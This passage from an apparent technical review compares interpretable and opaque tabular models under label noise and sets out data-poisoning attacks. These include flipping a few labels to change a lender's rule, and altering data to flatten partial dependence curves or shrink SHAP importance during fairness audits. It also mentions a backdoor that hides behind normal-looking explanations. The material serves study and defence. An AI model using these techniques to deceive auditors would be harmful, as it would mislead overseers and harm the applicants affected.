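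Real data contain many such ties. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) extended CORELS to find every good list instead of only the best. On the COMPAS data, they found 23,354 lists of up to three rules, including the default rule, with error rates within 15 percentage points of the best. One was 62.5% accurate and predicted reoffending for defendants with juvenile felonies and a current felony charge, or with more than three prior offences and no juvenile misdemeanours. Another was 60.9% accurate and used sex combined with juvenile crimes, or being aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences. The two lists gave different predictions for 32.5% of the defendants.

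The lists still disagreed under a much stricter tolerance. Among lists within one point of the best, at least one contradicted the best list for 29% of defendants, and one list alone differed from it on 11%. Mata and colleagues did not flip any labels, so this disagreement did not come from added noise. A list learned after a few flips could easily be another list in this set.

Semenova and colleagues tested whether noise increases this kind of disagreement. Their measure, *pattern diversity*, takes all the distinct sets of predictions that good models make and averages how often two of them differ:

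(2 / n) × Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the share of those sets that label record i correctly. Diversity rose with noise on most of the 12 datasets but stayed about the same on two, including FICO. They prove only that an upper limit on it rises. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes the same problem for post-hoc explanations, since feature importance can vary widely between models that predict equally well.

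A lender can check for rival explanations before relying on one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a faster way to approximate the set of good sparse trees. A modified version of the method is guaranteed to find every good rule list up to a chosen depth.

### Learning curves for trees and logistic regression

Semenova and colleagues compared simple and complex models within a class. Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, compared two classes of model on 36 real datasets and found a similar pattern. They trained each method on samples of increasing size, up to 1.2 million records for the largest dataset, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

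They measured how separable the classes were by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each dataset's separability was the highest AUC that any method reached. Three datasets were so easy that all the methods scored almost perfectly, and the rest fell into two groups:

| Highest AUC | Datasets | Trees more accurate | No clear winner | Logistic regression more accurate |
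|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 or less | 13 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

These counts come from the paper's results table and are for the largest training sets. According to the text, trees won on 19 of 21 datasets in the upper group, but the table lists only 20.

Perlich and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in flexibility. Trees can find complicated structure when the signal is clear, but because they search so extensively, they fit noise when it is not. Logistic regression needs less data because it has few parameters to estimate, but its accuracy soon stops improving as more data is added.

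Several datasets are exceptions. Logistic regression won on a dataset about company reputations, with an AUC of 0.93. Trees won on the patent data, where the highest AUC was only 0.75, but they needed more than 100,000 training examples to overtake logistic regression. They also won on accuracy on the bacteria data, at 0.79, and were still improving at the largest training size. With more data, both datasets might have moved into the upper group. On the census income data, trees became more accurate at around 10,000 examples, but logistic regression still ranked people better at nearly 40,000.

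The best method often changed with sample size, and one method led at every training size on only 14 of the 36 datasets. By choosing a convenient training size for each dataset, someone could report that trees had 22 wins and one loss on accuracy, or that they had eight wins and 14 losses.

The study varied sample size, but it only measured how separability correlated with which model won. Using AUC to measure separability is also partly circular, because a dataset gets a high AUC when trees find structure that logistic regression misses. A low AUC may result from wrong labels, unpredictable outcomes, missing features or too little data.

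The results are also weaker evidence about readable trees than the title suggests. The researchers counted a win for either of two tree methods as a win for trees. One was *bagging*, which averages many trees and is therefore opaque. The other was a single unpruned tree, which can be too large to read.

Flipping labels would probably favour logistic regression because it makes the sample effectively smaller. Ghosh and colleagues found that when a fraction r of labels is flipped, trees need about 1 / (1 − 2r)² times as many records to rank splits reliably. If the same factor applied to the sample size at which trees overtake logistic regression on the census data, that size would rise from 10,000 examples to about 28,000 at r = 0.2. Trees should still overtake with enough data, since symmetric flips do not change which Gini split is best.

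### Recent benchmarks of dataset properties

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven interpretable classifiers on 79 real datasets and found no comparable dividing line. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The results of the other five, including logistic regression and trees, overlapped too much to rank them.

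They then correlated the results with properties such as sample size, number of features, class balance and how often a record's nearest neighbour has the other label. In one clear pattern, logistic regression moved up the ranking and ordinary trees moved down when a single feature separated the classes well. Optimised sparse trees were sensitive to class imbalance. A model trained on these properties to predict how far one method would beat another rarely did better than guessing the average difference. The properties did not include whether the feature names were meaningful, although this mattered for CLIPPER.

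Billa and colleagues did not vary the training size within a dataset, and they limited trees to six levels, while Perlich and colleagues let theirs grow freely. Either difference could explain why the two studies disagree. Billa and colleagues deliberately changed only one property, the share of positive cases in the test set. They varied it by up to a factor of two, and the classifiers remained hard to rank.

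Their results support only part of Rudin's case for optimised trees. The optimised trees were much smaller than ordinary trees and nearly as accurate, so small trees seem to be common among accurate ones. But optimising the trees did not make them more accurate, and training took about 100 times as long.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) studies interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The best and worst of four interpretable methods differed in average AUC by 0.010 on real datasets and 0.020 on synthetic ones. A new method designed to find interactions gained most on datasets built around pairs of features that predict little on their own. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the real and synthetic datasets also differ in other ways.

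### Opaque models on noisy data

In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients with known risks, varying the sample size (four values from 200 to 3,000), the event rate (3%, 10% or 30%) and the relationship between features and risk (four types, one with interactions). Ebrahim then compared three opaque pretrained models with a form of logistic regression that stays stable when events are rare.

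TabPFN-3.5 and logistic regression were equally close to the true risks, within a preset margin, in 44 of the 48 combinations. TabPFN-3.5 was better in the other four, all with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. Interactions did not give it an advantage in larger samples. However, in 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the opaque models were better by more than the margin in 25% to 38% and worse in none. The margins were also wide enough to hide real differences, since even perfect predictions counted as equivalent to logistic regression in 12 of the 48 combinations.

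Ebrahim did not flip any labels, so the only noise was chance in who had the event. *TabICLv2* (2026) tests the effect of wrong labels by replacing up to half of the training labels in six nearly noise-free datasets with random ones. Replacing half flips about a quarter of all training labels if both labels are equally likely. Two pretrained models, TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5, resisted the noise better than tree-based methods did. Most tree-based methods in such benchmarks are large ensembles, so the test mainly compares opaque learners with each other.

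*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's AUC did not fall with up to 35% of labels flipped. The test labels were presumably clean, because if 35% of them had been flipped too, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.65 with classes of equal size. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, which symmetric flips preserve, so a constant AUC does not show that the probabilities stayed accurate.

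The strongest evidence that opaque models outperform readable ones on noisy data is still the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which TabPFN stayed close to the best possible classifier with 30% of labels flipped while linear discriminant analysis did not. But a more flexible readable model might have done as well as TabPFN. In their curved problem, the boundary is a circle, and the squared distance from its centre is a sum of one term for each of two features. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per feature, could represent that boundary almost exactly. In their linear problem, linear discriminant analysis got only the intercept wrong, so someone who knew the flip rate could correct it.

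## Poisoned training data against linear models and decision trees

Nobody chose which labels would be wrong in the noise experiments so far, but an attacker can concentrate every change on the few records that determine the result.

### Three flips out of forty

Suppose a lender has 40 past borrowers and wants a rule with a single split:

| Missed payments | Borrowers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | all repaid |
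| 1 | 5 | all repaid |
| 2 | 7 | all defaulted |
| 3 | 8 | all defaulted |

The best split predicts default for anyone with two or more missed payments and makes no mistakes. An attacker relabels three of the five borrowers with one missed payment as defaults. The original rule gets those three wrong, while a rule that predicts default for anyone with one or more missed payments gets only two wrong. The learner switches to the stricter rule, whether it counts mistakes or uses the Gini gain, and the lender starts refusing everyone who has missed a payment.

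Random flips would rarely change the split. If three of the 40 labels flip at random, the split changes only when all three belong to those five borrowers, which has a 1 in 988 chance.

Rule lists have the same weakness. In the earlier example, CORELS kept a rule for 15 of the lender's 1,000 borrowers because it removed mistakes on 1.5% of the data, more than the 1% penalty. If an attacker flips three of those 15 labels, the rule removes 12 mistakes and adds three, so its net gain drops to 0.9% and CORELS deletes it. Three random flips would have this effect about once in 365,000 attempts. Inserting a false rule takes many more flips, at least 16 for a group of 20 borrowers who all repaid. An attacker who can change only a few labels would therefore do better to remove a true rule about a small group.

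### The limit for malicious errors

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an adversary who knows the true rule and has unlimited computing power. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β, and otherwise the adversary replaces it with anything at all. A learner that must keep its error below ε in each class can tolerate only

β < ε / (1 + ε).

A learner can reach 90% accuracy only if the adversary controls less than 9.1% of the examples, and 99% accuracy only if the adversary controls less than 1%. This limit holds for every learning method and any amount of data, and it applies to decision lists, among other kinds of rule.

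The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. In the first, 10% of the borrowers who repay live in town A, and 10% of those who default live in town B. In the second, the towns are swapped. The adversary controls one record in eleven. In the first situation, the adversary inserts false repayments from B and false defaults from A. Genuine repayments from A then make up 10/11 × 10% = 9.1% of the recorded repayments, and false ones from B make up another 9.1%. In the second, the adversary inserts false repayments from A and false defaults from B, which produces the same records. The learner has to guess which town repays, and a wrong guess leads to a 10% error in both classes.

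Random flips at a rate below one half can't create such a tie, since they preserve each town's majority. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that efficient methods can reach high accuracy at any random flip rate safely below one half, but that under several kinds of attack, the noise rate is essentially the lowest error a learner can guarantee.

A learner's tolerance of random label flips depends on seeing both classes. Kearns and Li consider a learner that sees only positive examples and looks for a single rule of conditions joined by "and". They prove that with n yes/no features and an allowed error rate of ε, the fraction of wrong examples must be below ε / (n − 1), even if the errors are random. With 11 features and a target of 90% accuracy, less than 1% of the examples can be wrong.

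A learner can come fairly close to the general limit. Kearns and Li show that if β is below ε/4, any rule that makes nearly the fewest possible mistakes on a large sample has an error below ε. For 90% accuracy, the rate of malicious errors must therefore be below 2.5%. The guarantee covers CORELS if its penalty is tiny. It doesn't cover logistic regression, because logistic regression minimises a convex loss instead of the number of mistakes, and greedy trees have no such guarantee either.

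For linear models, the gap between the classes also matters. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* gives an efficient algorithm that tolerates a noise rate on the order of εγ√log(1/γ), where γ is the size of the gap, so it tolerates less noise when the gap is narrow. The paper also proves a limit on methods that minimise a convex loss.

### Which datasets resist poisoning

These limits describe the worst possible dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, measured how much real datasets differ. Their attacker tries to lower overall accuracy by adding records equal to 3% of the training set. The attacker knows the data and the learning algorithm but can use only permitted feature values, such as pixel brightness between 0 and 1. The researchers ran several published attacks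 and took the most damaging result. These are the figures for logistic regression:

| Dataset | Error before | Increase (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 2.2% | 1.8 | 6.13 | 0.27 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.6% | 2.3 | 6.28 | 0.27 |
| Adult (income) | 20.1% | 2.5 | 4.62 | 0.27 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 5.1% | 5.8 | 4.31 | 0.16 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1.7% | 6.8 | 5.03 | 0.09 |
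| Enron (spam), filtered | 0.3% | 33.0 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.5% | 33.1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

The last two columns use the score that the clean model gives each record, which in logistic regression is z. *Separation* is the difference between the average scores of the two classes, and *spread* is the standard deviation of the scores within each class. The *permitted range* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that an added record could have. On the Enron data, this range is roughly 100 times the separation, so one added email can change the weights far more than a typical genuine one.

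Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit that explains why the range matters. After the worst possible attack, the error is at most

clean loss + poisoned share × loss at the full permitted range.

For a support vector machine, the last loss is one plus the range. With a clean loss of 0.05 and 3% poison, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 20% if the range is 4. If the range is 40, the limit is 128%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%.

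They also derive the worst attack exactly for a simplified case with one feature and two normally distributed classes of equal size. The attack either moves the threshold or, if the permitted range is wide enough, reverses the rule. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the clean rule is wrong 2.3% of the time and the reversed rule 97.7%. Greater separation between the classes makes the rule harder to reverse but increases the error rate if it is reversed.

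A model's accuracy before the attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to poisoning. Removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary to make the filtered Enron set cut the initial error from 2.5% to 0.3% but left the damage from the attack almost unchanged. The Adult data had the highest initial error and one of the smallest increases in error after the attack.

The evidence is limited because the seven datasets come from only four sources, and Suya and colleagues describe their main finding as a correlation. They calculated the two ratios using only the test cases that the clean model got right. When they included all the test cases, the ratios for Adult matched its final error but not the increase in error.

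Their test of a defence suggests that the ratio of separation to range and the ratio of separation to spread both matter. Removing extreme records from Enron before training a support vector machine raised its ratio of separation to range from 0.01 to 0.11, above the 0.05 for Dogfish. The defended Enron model still lost 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 without the defence, while the same type of model on Dogfish lost 7.9. Enron's ratio of separation to spread had stayed at 1.18, against 5.14 for Dogfish, so the overlap between its classes probably kept the model vulnerable.

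Better features helped more. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of increasing quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage fell, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. But a linear model built on neural-network features is no longer readable, so this defence removes the main reason for choosing a linear model.

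Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, found similarly large differences between datasets. When the attacker added records equal to 5% of the training set, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on breast cancer biopsies, 13.2 on banknotes and 26.0 on Spambase, another spam dataset. Banknote accuracy kept falling as the attacker added more records, while most of the damage to Spambase had already occurred at 5%. On stock-market data, accuracy fell by about one point at most, but only because the clean model's accuracy was 51.2%, barely better than guessing.

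The researchers warn that their experiments do not establish a general rule about which datasets are vulnerable, because they did not measure the possible causes. Their attacker could use impossible values, such as fractions for biopsy scores that are always whole numbers, which may exaggerate the danger. But their search may also have missed the most damaging attack. Still, spam data was very vulnerable in both studies, plausibly because most words are missing from most emails, so the permitted values extend far beyond the usual ones.

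### Changing a single prediction

An attacker who wants a loan only needs to change the lender's decision on their own application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier gives one chosen case the desired label. They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete, meaning no efficient method is known, so their tool computes a lower and an upper bound.

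On a dataset of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough to make the model classify one particular 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound on the share of labels that must change to alter a prediction ranged from about 1% for these digits to nearly a third for a loan dataset. For census income data it was 3%.

The loan figure overstates how safe the data are. The definition requires a classifier that matches every label after the attack, so each record that a linear model would get wrong anyway counts as a change. A rival method that uses knowledge of the fitted model found a set of label changes for 60% of the loan applicants, averaging 42 of the 11,200 labels, but retraining on the changed labels often failed to produce the desired prediction. The lower bounds also assume that the classifier matches every label. An ordinary logistic regression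 seldom does, so an attacker might succeed with fewer changes than the bounds suggest. The bounds were also weak, averaging less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets.

### Attacks on trees

In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) studied an attacker who knows the whole training process and chooses which labels to flip. A single flip seldom changes a tree's first question, which depends on every record, but lower questions depend on fewer records and change more easily. The reported results are for random forests of 2 to 15 trees, not single trees. With 10% of labels flipped, the F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.58 on wine data, from 0.92 to 0.70 on Spambase and from 0.97 to 0.72 on breast cancer data. The researchers left random flips out of the comparison because those flips did so little damage.

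Two general defences recovered part of the loss. One relabels records whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours, and the other trains many models on small subsets and takes a vote. Each raised F1 by an average of 0.15 but left it 0.16 to 0.17 below the clean score. On the breast cancer data, however, voting restored F1 to the clean score of 0.97. The classes in that data are easy to tell apart, since a tree with a single question scores 0.95. Costa and colleagues also found their breast cancer data hard to poison.

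Some of the forests' losses may be due to the depth of their trees. The trees could have up to 25 levels, and deep trees tend to have small leaves. The attack might do less damage to a short tree with a minimum leaf size, but the published results do not include that comparison.

### Proving that a tree's prediction cannot change

A lender could also try to prove that a given decision does not depend on any small group of records. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool for doing this. Antidote assumes that an attacker may have added up to n records to the training set, and that nobody knows which. If the tree would make the same prediction no matter which records, up to n, were removed from the training set, the attacker cannot have affected that prediction.

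"Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees" gives a small example with 13 points, each with one numerical feature and a white or black label. The best split puts nine points on one side, seven of them white, and four black points on the other. Checking every way to remove up to two points would require training 92 trees. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, the number rises to about 10²³.

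Antidote avoids this by working with ranges. It stores the training set together with the number n, and the pair stands for every dataset that could remain after up to n removals. To check a case, it follows only the path that the case would take through the tree:

1. For each possible question, it calculates the best and worst scores that the question could have after the removals.
2. It keeps every question that could turn out to be the best.
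3. It keeps the records on the same side as the case, and updates n.
4. At the end of the path, it calculates the lowest and highest possible share of each class. If the lowest share of one class is above the highest share of every other, the prediction is certified.

In the example, removing any two points does not make another split better. On the mostly white side, 7 of the 9 points are white. Removing two white points lowers the white share from 78% to 71%, and removing both black points raises it to 100%. White keeps its majority in both cases, so the prediction does not change.

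One test used greyscale images of the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training records and trees at most two splits deep. Antidote certified the predictions for 38 of 100 test images against up to 64 added records, about 0.5% of the training set. Each proof covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible datasets and took about 800 seconds on average. The trees were 97.6% accurate.

The other 62 images may also be safe, because the method can fail to prove that a safe image is safe. It loses precision when it merges the results of several questions that could each be the best. In one variation on the small example, two questions each leave five points with at most one removed, but merging them gives nine points with up to five removed. Keeping the possibilities separate avoids this but takes more time and memory. On black-and-white versions of the images, with trees three questions deep and up to 64 added records,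 keeping them separate certified 52 images instead of 15 and raised the average time from 0.7 to 32 seconds.

Features with many possible values are harder still. On greyscale images with trees three levels deep, every attempt that kept the possibilities separate ran out of time, even when the attacker had added only 0.05% of the records. The version that merges them never ran out of time, but it certifies fewer predictions as trees get deeper. Drews and colleagues tested trees of up to four levels, which covers many trees that people can read. But a loan file with exact incomes and debts would pose the same difficulty as the greyscale images.

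The certificate also covers only added records. If an attacker flips the label of an existing borrower, removing that record does not restore the original data, so the certificate does not cover the three flips at the start of this section. It also guarantees only the prediction, and the questions along the path that explain it may change. An applicant with a certified refusal could therefore get a different reason from a tree trained without the attacker's records.

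### Whether a readable model exposes the attack

None of these experiments showed a poisoned model to a person, so we can only infer the benefit of readability from what the attacks change. Some changes would be obvious. If an attack reversed a rule, as in the one-feature case, missed payments would raise the predicted chance of repayment in the printed model, and any loan officer would question that. Rudin's engineers found faults in their records by discussing a readable model, although nobody had planted those faults.

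The attacks in the two loan examples would be much harder to spot. A rule that refuses applicants after one missed payment looks like a cautious version of the original, and a rule that CORELS has deleted doesn't appear in the printed model. Comparing each new model with the previous one would reveal both changes, but it would also raise false alarms, since ordinary retraining can change the rules too. Publishing the model also helps the attacker, who can use the printed threshold to work out which borrowers are closest to it.

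Reading the model also doesn't reveal which records are wrong. Gupta and colleagues consider it impractical to check training data by hand because datasets are so large, but their method could narrow the search. A customer who disputes a decision could ask for a small set of training labels that, if changed, would reverse it, and then check whether those labels are correct. That would mean checking two images for the handwritten 0, but an average of about 2,500 records for the census data.

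## Poisoned data against explanations of opaque models and against language-model rule writers

When a lender publishes its decision list, the list is the explanation, so an attacker can change the explanation only by changing the list. An opaque model's explanation comes from a separate calculation that uses its own data, and an attacker can alter those data without changing any lending decision.

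### Partial dependence on four borrowers

*Partial dependence* is a model's average prediction as one feature varies. To compute it at a value z, a program sets that feature to z in every record, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions:

PD(z) = (1 / N) × Σ f(record i with the feature set to z),

where N is the number of records and f is the model. Repeating this for many values of z gives a curve, such as the average predicted chance of repayment at each age.

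Suppose an opaque model predicts a 90% chance of repayment for anyone who earns at least 40,000. Below that income, it predicts 80% for applicants aged 30 or over and 30% for younger ones. An auditor with four records would compute the following:

| Income on record | Prediction at age 25 | Prediction at age 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 30,000 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
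| 60,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The curve rises by 25 points between the two ages, which shows the penalty for young applicants. If the lender first changes the two lower incomes to 45,000, both averages become 0.90 and the curve is flat, even though the model still gives a 25-year-old who earns 30,000 a 30% chance.

The trick depends on an interaction between age and income in the model, where age matters only at low incomes. If the model instead added an age term to an income term, false incomes would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

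### Bending the curve while the model stays fixed

*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) automated the search for such changes. Its main algorithm makes many copies of the dataset, adds random noise to them, swaps columns between them, and keeps the copies whose partial dependence curves are closest to a chosen target. It needs only the model's predictions. A second algorithm follows gradients and works for models such as neural networks. Neither algorithm retrains the model or changes the plotted feature.

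They tested the attack on medical records of heart patients and on an artificial problem with the outcome

y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅,

where every feature lies between 0 and 1. The attack targeted the curve for X₁, which interacts only with X₂. If X₂ is 0.5 in every record, the true curve for X₁ rises all the way. If X₂ is 1, the curve peaks in the middle and falls back to where it started.

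On the heart data, changing two columns could make a support vector machine's predictions appear either to rise or to fall with age. Changing three columns moved the plotted value for sex between about 0.5, which would hide any reliance on sex, and about 0.7, which would look suspicious. The altered data differed from the originals by an average of 0.021 to 0.027 on a distance measure that is zero for identical distributions. That average may understate the change in the altered columns, because most columns did not change. If it covers all 13 features, the two altered columns in the age example moved by as much as 0.18 each. An auditor with the original file might well notice a shift of that size, but the attack assumes the auditor has never seen that file.

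The researchers also searched for the largest possible change to the curves of seven kinds of model. They published mean squared distances, and the square roots give a typical shift along the curve:

| Model | Heart data (percentage points) | Artificial data (outcome from 0 to 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 1.2 | 0.4 |
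| Support vector machine | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Neural network | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Decision tree | 2.8 | 0.6 |

These shifts are small, so the attack is less alarming here than in the chosen examples, though the search may have missed larger shifts. The linear model's curve hardly moved because the model has no interactions to exploit. The decision tree's curve moved most on the heart data, but anyone with a small tree can read it directly and doesn't need the curve.

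Baniecki and colleagues conclude that complex models are more vulnerable to manipulation. Gradient boosting fits this conclusion, since its typical shift on the heart data grew from 0.1 to 1.8 points as the number of trees rose from 10 to 320. But on the same data, random forests with more trees were harder to manipulate.

### How far a curve can move

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove limits on the damage. If the model stays fixed and its predictions lie between −B and B, the curve moves at any point by at most

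2B × d,

where d is the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of the other features. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Replacing 10% of the records makes d at most 0.1, so for predicted probabilities, where B is 1, the limit is 20 points. Probabilities cannot be negative, and using that fact halves the limit to 10 points. In the four-row example, the lender altered half of the records, and the curve at age 25 moved by 30 points out of a possible 50.

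Retraining on poisoned data instead changes the model itself. If the data used to compute the partial dependence curve stay the same, the curve moves by at most the largest change in any prediction. This includes predictions for impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, because partial dependence changes one feature without adjusting the others. Poisoned training data could therefore distort the curve by changing predictions only for combinations of features that no real applicant has, and test accuracy would not reveal it.

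*Conditional dependence* avoids impossible combinations of values by averaging only over records that already have roughly the value in question. In experiments with neural networks, however, it was on average less robust to altered data than partial dependence. Deliberate changes to the data usually altered the explanations drastically for the records of 768 patients tested for diabetes, but often had little effect on those for an artificial dataset.

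Stability can be a flaw in an explanation, because one that barely changes when the model changes drastically no longer describes that model. When the researchers added random noise to the weights of neural networks, *accumulated local effects*, which add up small changes in the prediction along a feature, often moved much less than the other two kinds of curve.

### Raising the price of a different decision

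A refused applicant is more likely to receive a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change that would reverse the decision, such as cutting debts to 40% of income. The size of that change is the *cost of recourse*. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who try to increase this cost by adding records to the training set. The paper also describes the partial dependence attack as a change to training data, but only the paper's own attack involves retraining the model.

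Suppose a classifier copies the label of the most similar past record. One past applicant with debts at 50% of income was refused, and another at 40% was approved. The boundary lies halfway, at 45%, so the refused applicant would have to cut debts by 5 percentage points. If an attacker adds a refused applicant at 45%, the boundary moves to 42.5% and the required cut grows to 7.5 points. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for this kind of classifier, an attacker can always increase the required change in this way. Their general algorithm takes refused cases near the boundary, uses a counterfactual tool to find changes that would get them approved, and adds records with those changes but labelled as refusals. The attacker needs the model's predictions and counterfactuals, but no knowledge of its internals.

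They tested a linear support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network on three datasets, with four ways of generating counterfactuals. "Nearest" returns the most similar training record that has the desired outcome, and DiCE looks for several different small changes. The other two, Prototypes and FACE, also require the result to look realistic. Cost is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The table gives the median increase, with the share of poisoned records in brackets:

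| Model | Dataset | Nearest (10%) | DiCE (10%) | Prototypes (20%) | FACE (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Credit | 4.94 | 7.59 | 8.33 | −0.91 |
| Linear | Diabetes | 2.28 | 2.23 | 2.46 | −0.03 |
| Linear | Crime | 9.81 | 9.45 | 14.22 | 15.24 |
| Random forest | Credit | 3.56 | 4.90 | 6.05 | 2.35 |
| Random forest | Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Random forest | Crime | 4.32 | 6.85 | 13.65 | 11.17 |
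| Neural network | Credit | 1.06 | 1.93 | 0.38 | 2.36 |
| Neural network | Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Neural network | Crime | 5.18 | 6.65 | 9.04 | 11.81 |

The cost rose in 33 of the 36 combinations. These increases are absolute, and they can't be converted into percentages without the original costs. The crime data's totals are larger, probably partly because the data have 100 features.

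The linear model fared worse than the neural network in 10 of the 12 comparisons. This is plausibly because a linear model can only shift or tilt its whole boundary, while a flexible model can bend its boundary around the false records and leave the rest unchanged. The linear model's readability gave no protection, because the counterfactuals accurately describe the retrained model, which does require the applicant to make the larger change.

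An attacker can also target one group. Poisoning only the records of one sex or race widened the gap in cost between the groups in 35 of 36 combinations, though usually by less than the overall cost rose in the main attack. The targeted attack also often needed more poisoned data, up to 50%.

Accuracy fell as the number of false records grew, and it fell most when the attack targeted everyone. A lender that tracks accuracy on trusted records would therefore get some warning. It would get no such warning about false data used to compute a partial dependence curve, because those data don't change the model's accuracy.

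The only defence the researchers tested was running two standard outlier detectors on the poisoned training sets. Both found a smaller share of the false records than flagging records at random, at the true poisoning rate, would have. The false records lie close to genuine refused applicants, so they do not look unusual. It took more poisoned data to affect Prototypes and FACE than the simpler methods, which suggests that requiring realistic counterfactuals may help.

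### SHAP and ordinary wrong labels

SHAP compares the prediction for one case with the average prediction over a *background sample*, and divides the difference among the features. For a linear model with independent features, each contribution is

weight × (value − background average).

In the loan model used earlier, the printed weight for missed payments is −1.5 whatever background data is used, so each missed payment lowers the log-odds of repayment by 1.5. The contribution reported for an applicant does depend on the background. For someone with two missed payments, it is −2.25 if the background average is 0.5 missed payments, but only −0.3 if someone picks a background with an average of 1.8.

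Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues used this weakness against fairness audits in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022). Without changing the model, they chose background records that cut the apparent importance of a sensitive feature by up to 90%, and the bias in the sample went undetected. Baniecki and Biecek altered the records instead of selecting them in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)* (2022), which covered healthcare and financial tasks.

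No known study flips training labels at random and measures how SHAP values change. In theory, if labels are flipped symmetrically at rate r, a model that learns the noisy probabilities exactly predicts (1 − 2r)f + r instead of the clean probability f. Every SHAP contribution to the probability then shrinks by the factor 1 − 2r, and the order of importance stays the same. A partial dependence curve flattens by the same factor. At a flip rate of 0.2, the curve in the four-row example would rise from 0.56 to 0.71 instead of from 0.60 to 0.85. Counterfactuals would not change if the cut-off is one half.

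One-sided errors are worse. The lender whose software recorded 40% of repaid loans as defaults effectively raised its cut-off to 83%. Every counterfactual explanation then requires a larger change from the applicant, as it would after a deliberate attack.

Real models learn from limited data, and their attributions are unstable even with correct labels. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the share of feature pairs without a stable order rose from 23% to 37% when the train-test split varied as well as the random seed. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) reports that adding many irrelevant features distorted the ranking of features that strongly predicted the outcome.

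Averaging can reduce this random variation. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, 2026) refits the model on many resamples of the data and ranks features by how strong and stable their SHAP values are. This ranking identified the relevant features better than a single run did. Averaging would not correct a systematic error, though, because every resample contains about the same share of wrong labels.

Averaging can also make an explanation vulnerable when several organisations contribute to it. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which participants train a shared model without pooling their records and submit summaries of which features matter. The system combines these summaries with a median or a trimmed mean. If four banks put the importance of missed payments at 0.38, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 and a dishonest fifth reports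 zero, the mean falls to 0.32 but the median is 0.40. The researchers report greater resistance to poisoned attributions, with the same accuracy as standard shared training.

### What a transparent model rules out

A post-hoc explanation can stop matching the model's predictions, which cannot happen with a transparent model. The attacks on partial dependence and SHAP change the explanation but not the predictions. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek also describes a backdoor called "full disguise", in which a hidden pattern in the input changes the prediction while the explanation still looks normal.

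A false published version of a transparent model is also easy to expose. If a lender publishes one decision list and uses another, a single past decision that contradicts the published list proves that the list is false. A partial dependence curve is an average over records that the reader may never see, so no single decision can contradict it.

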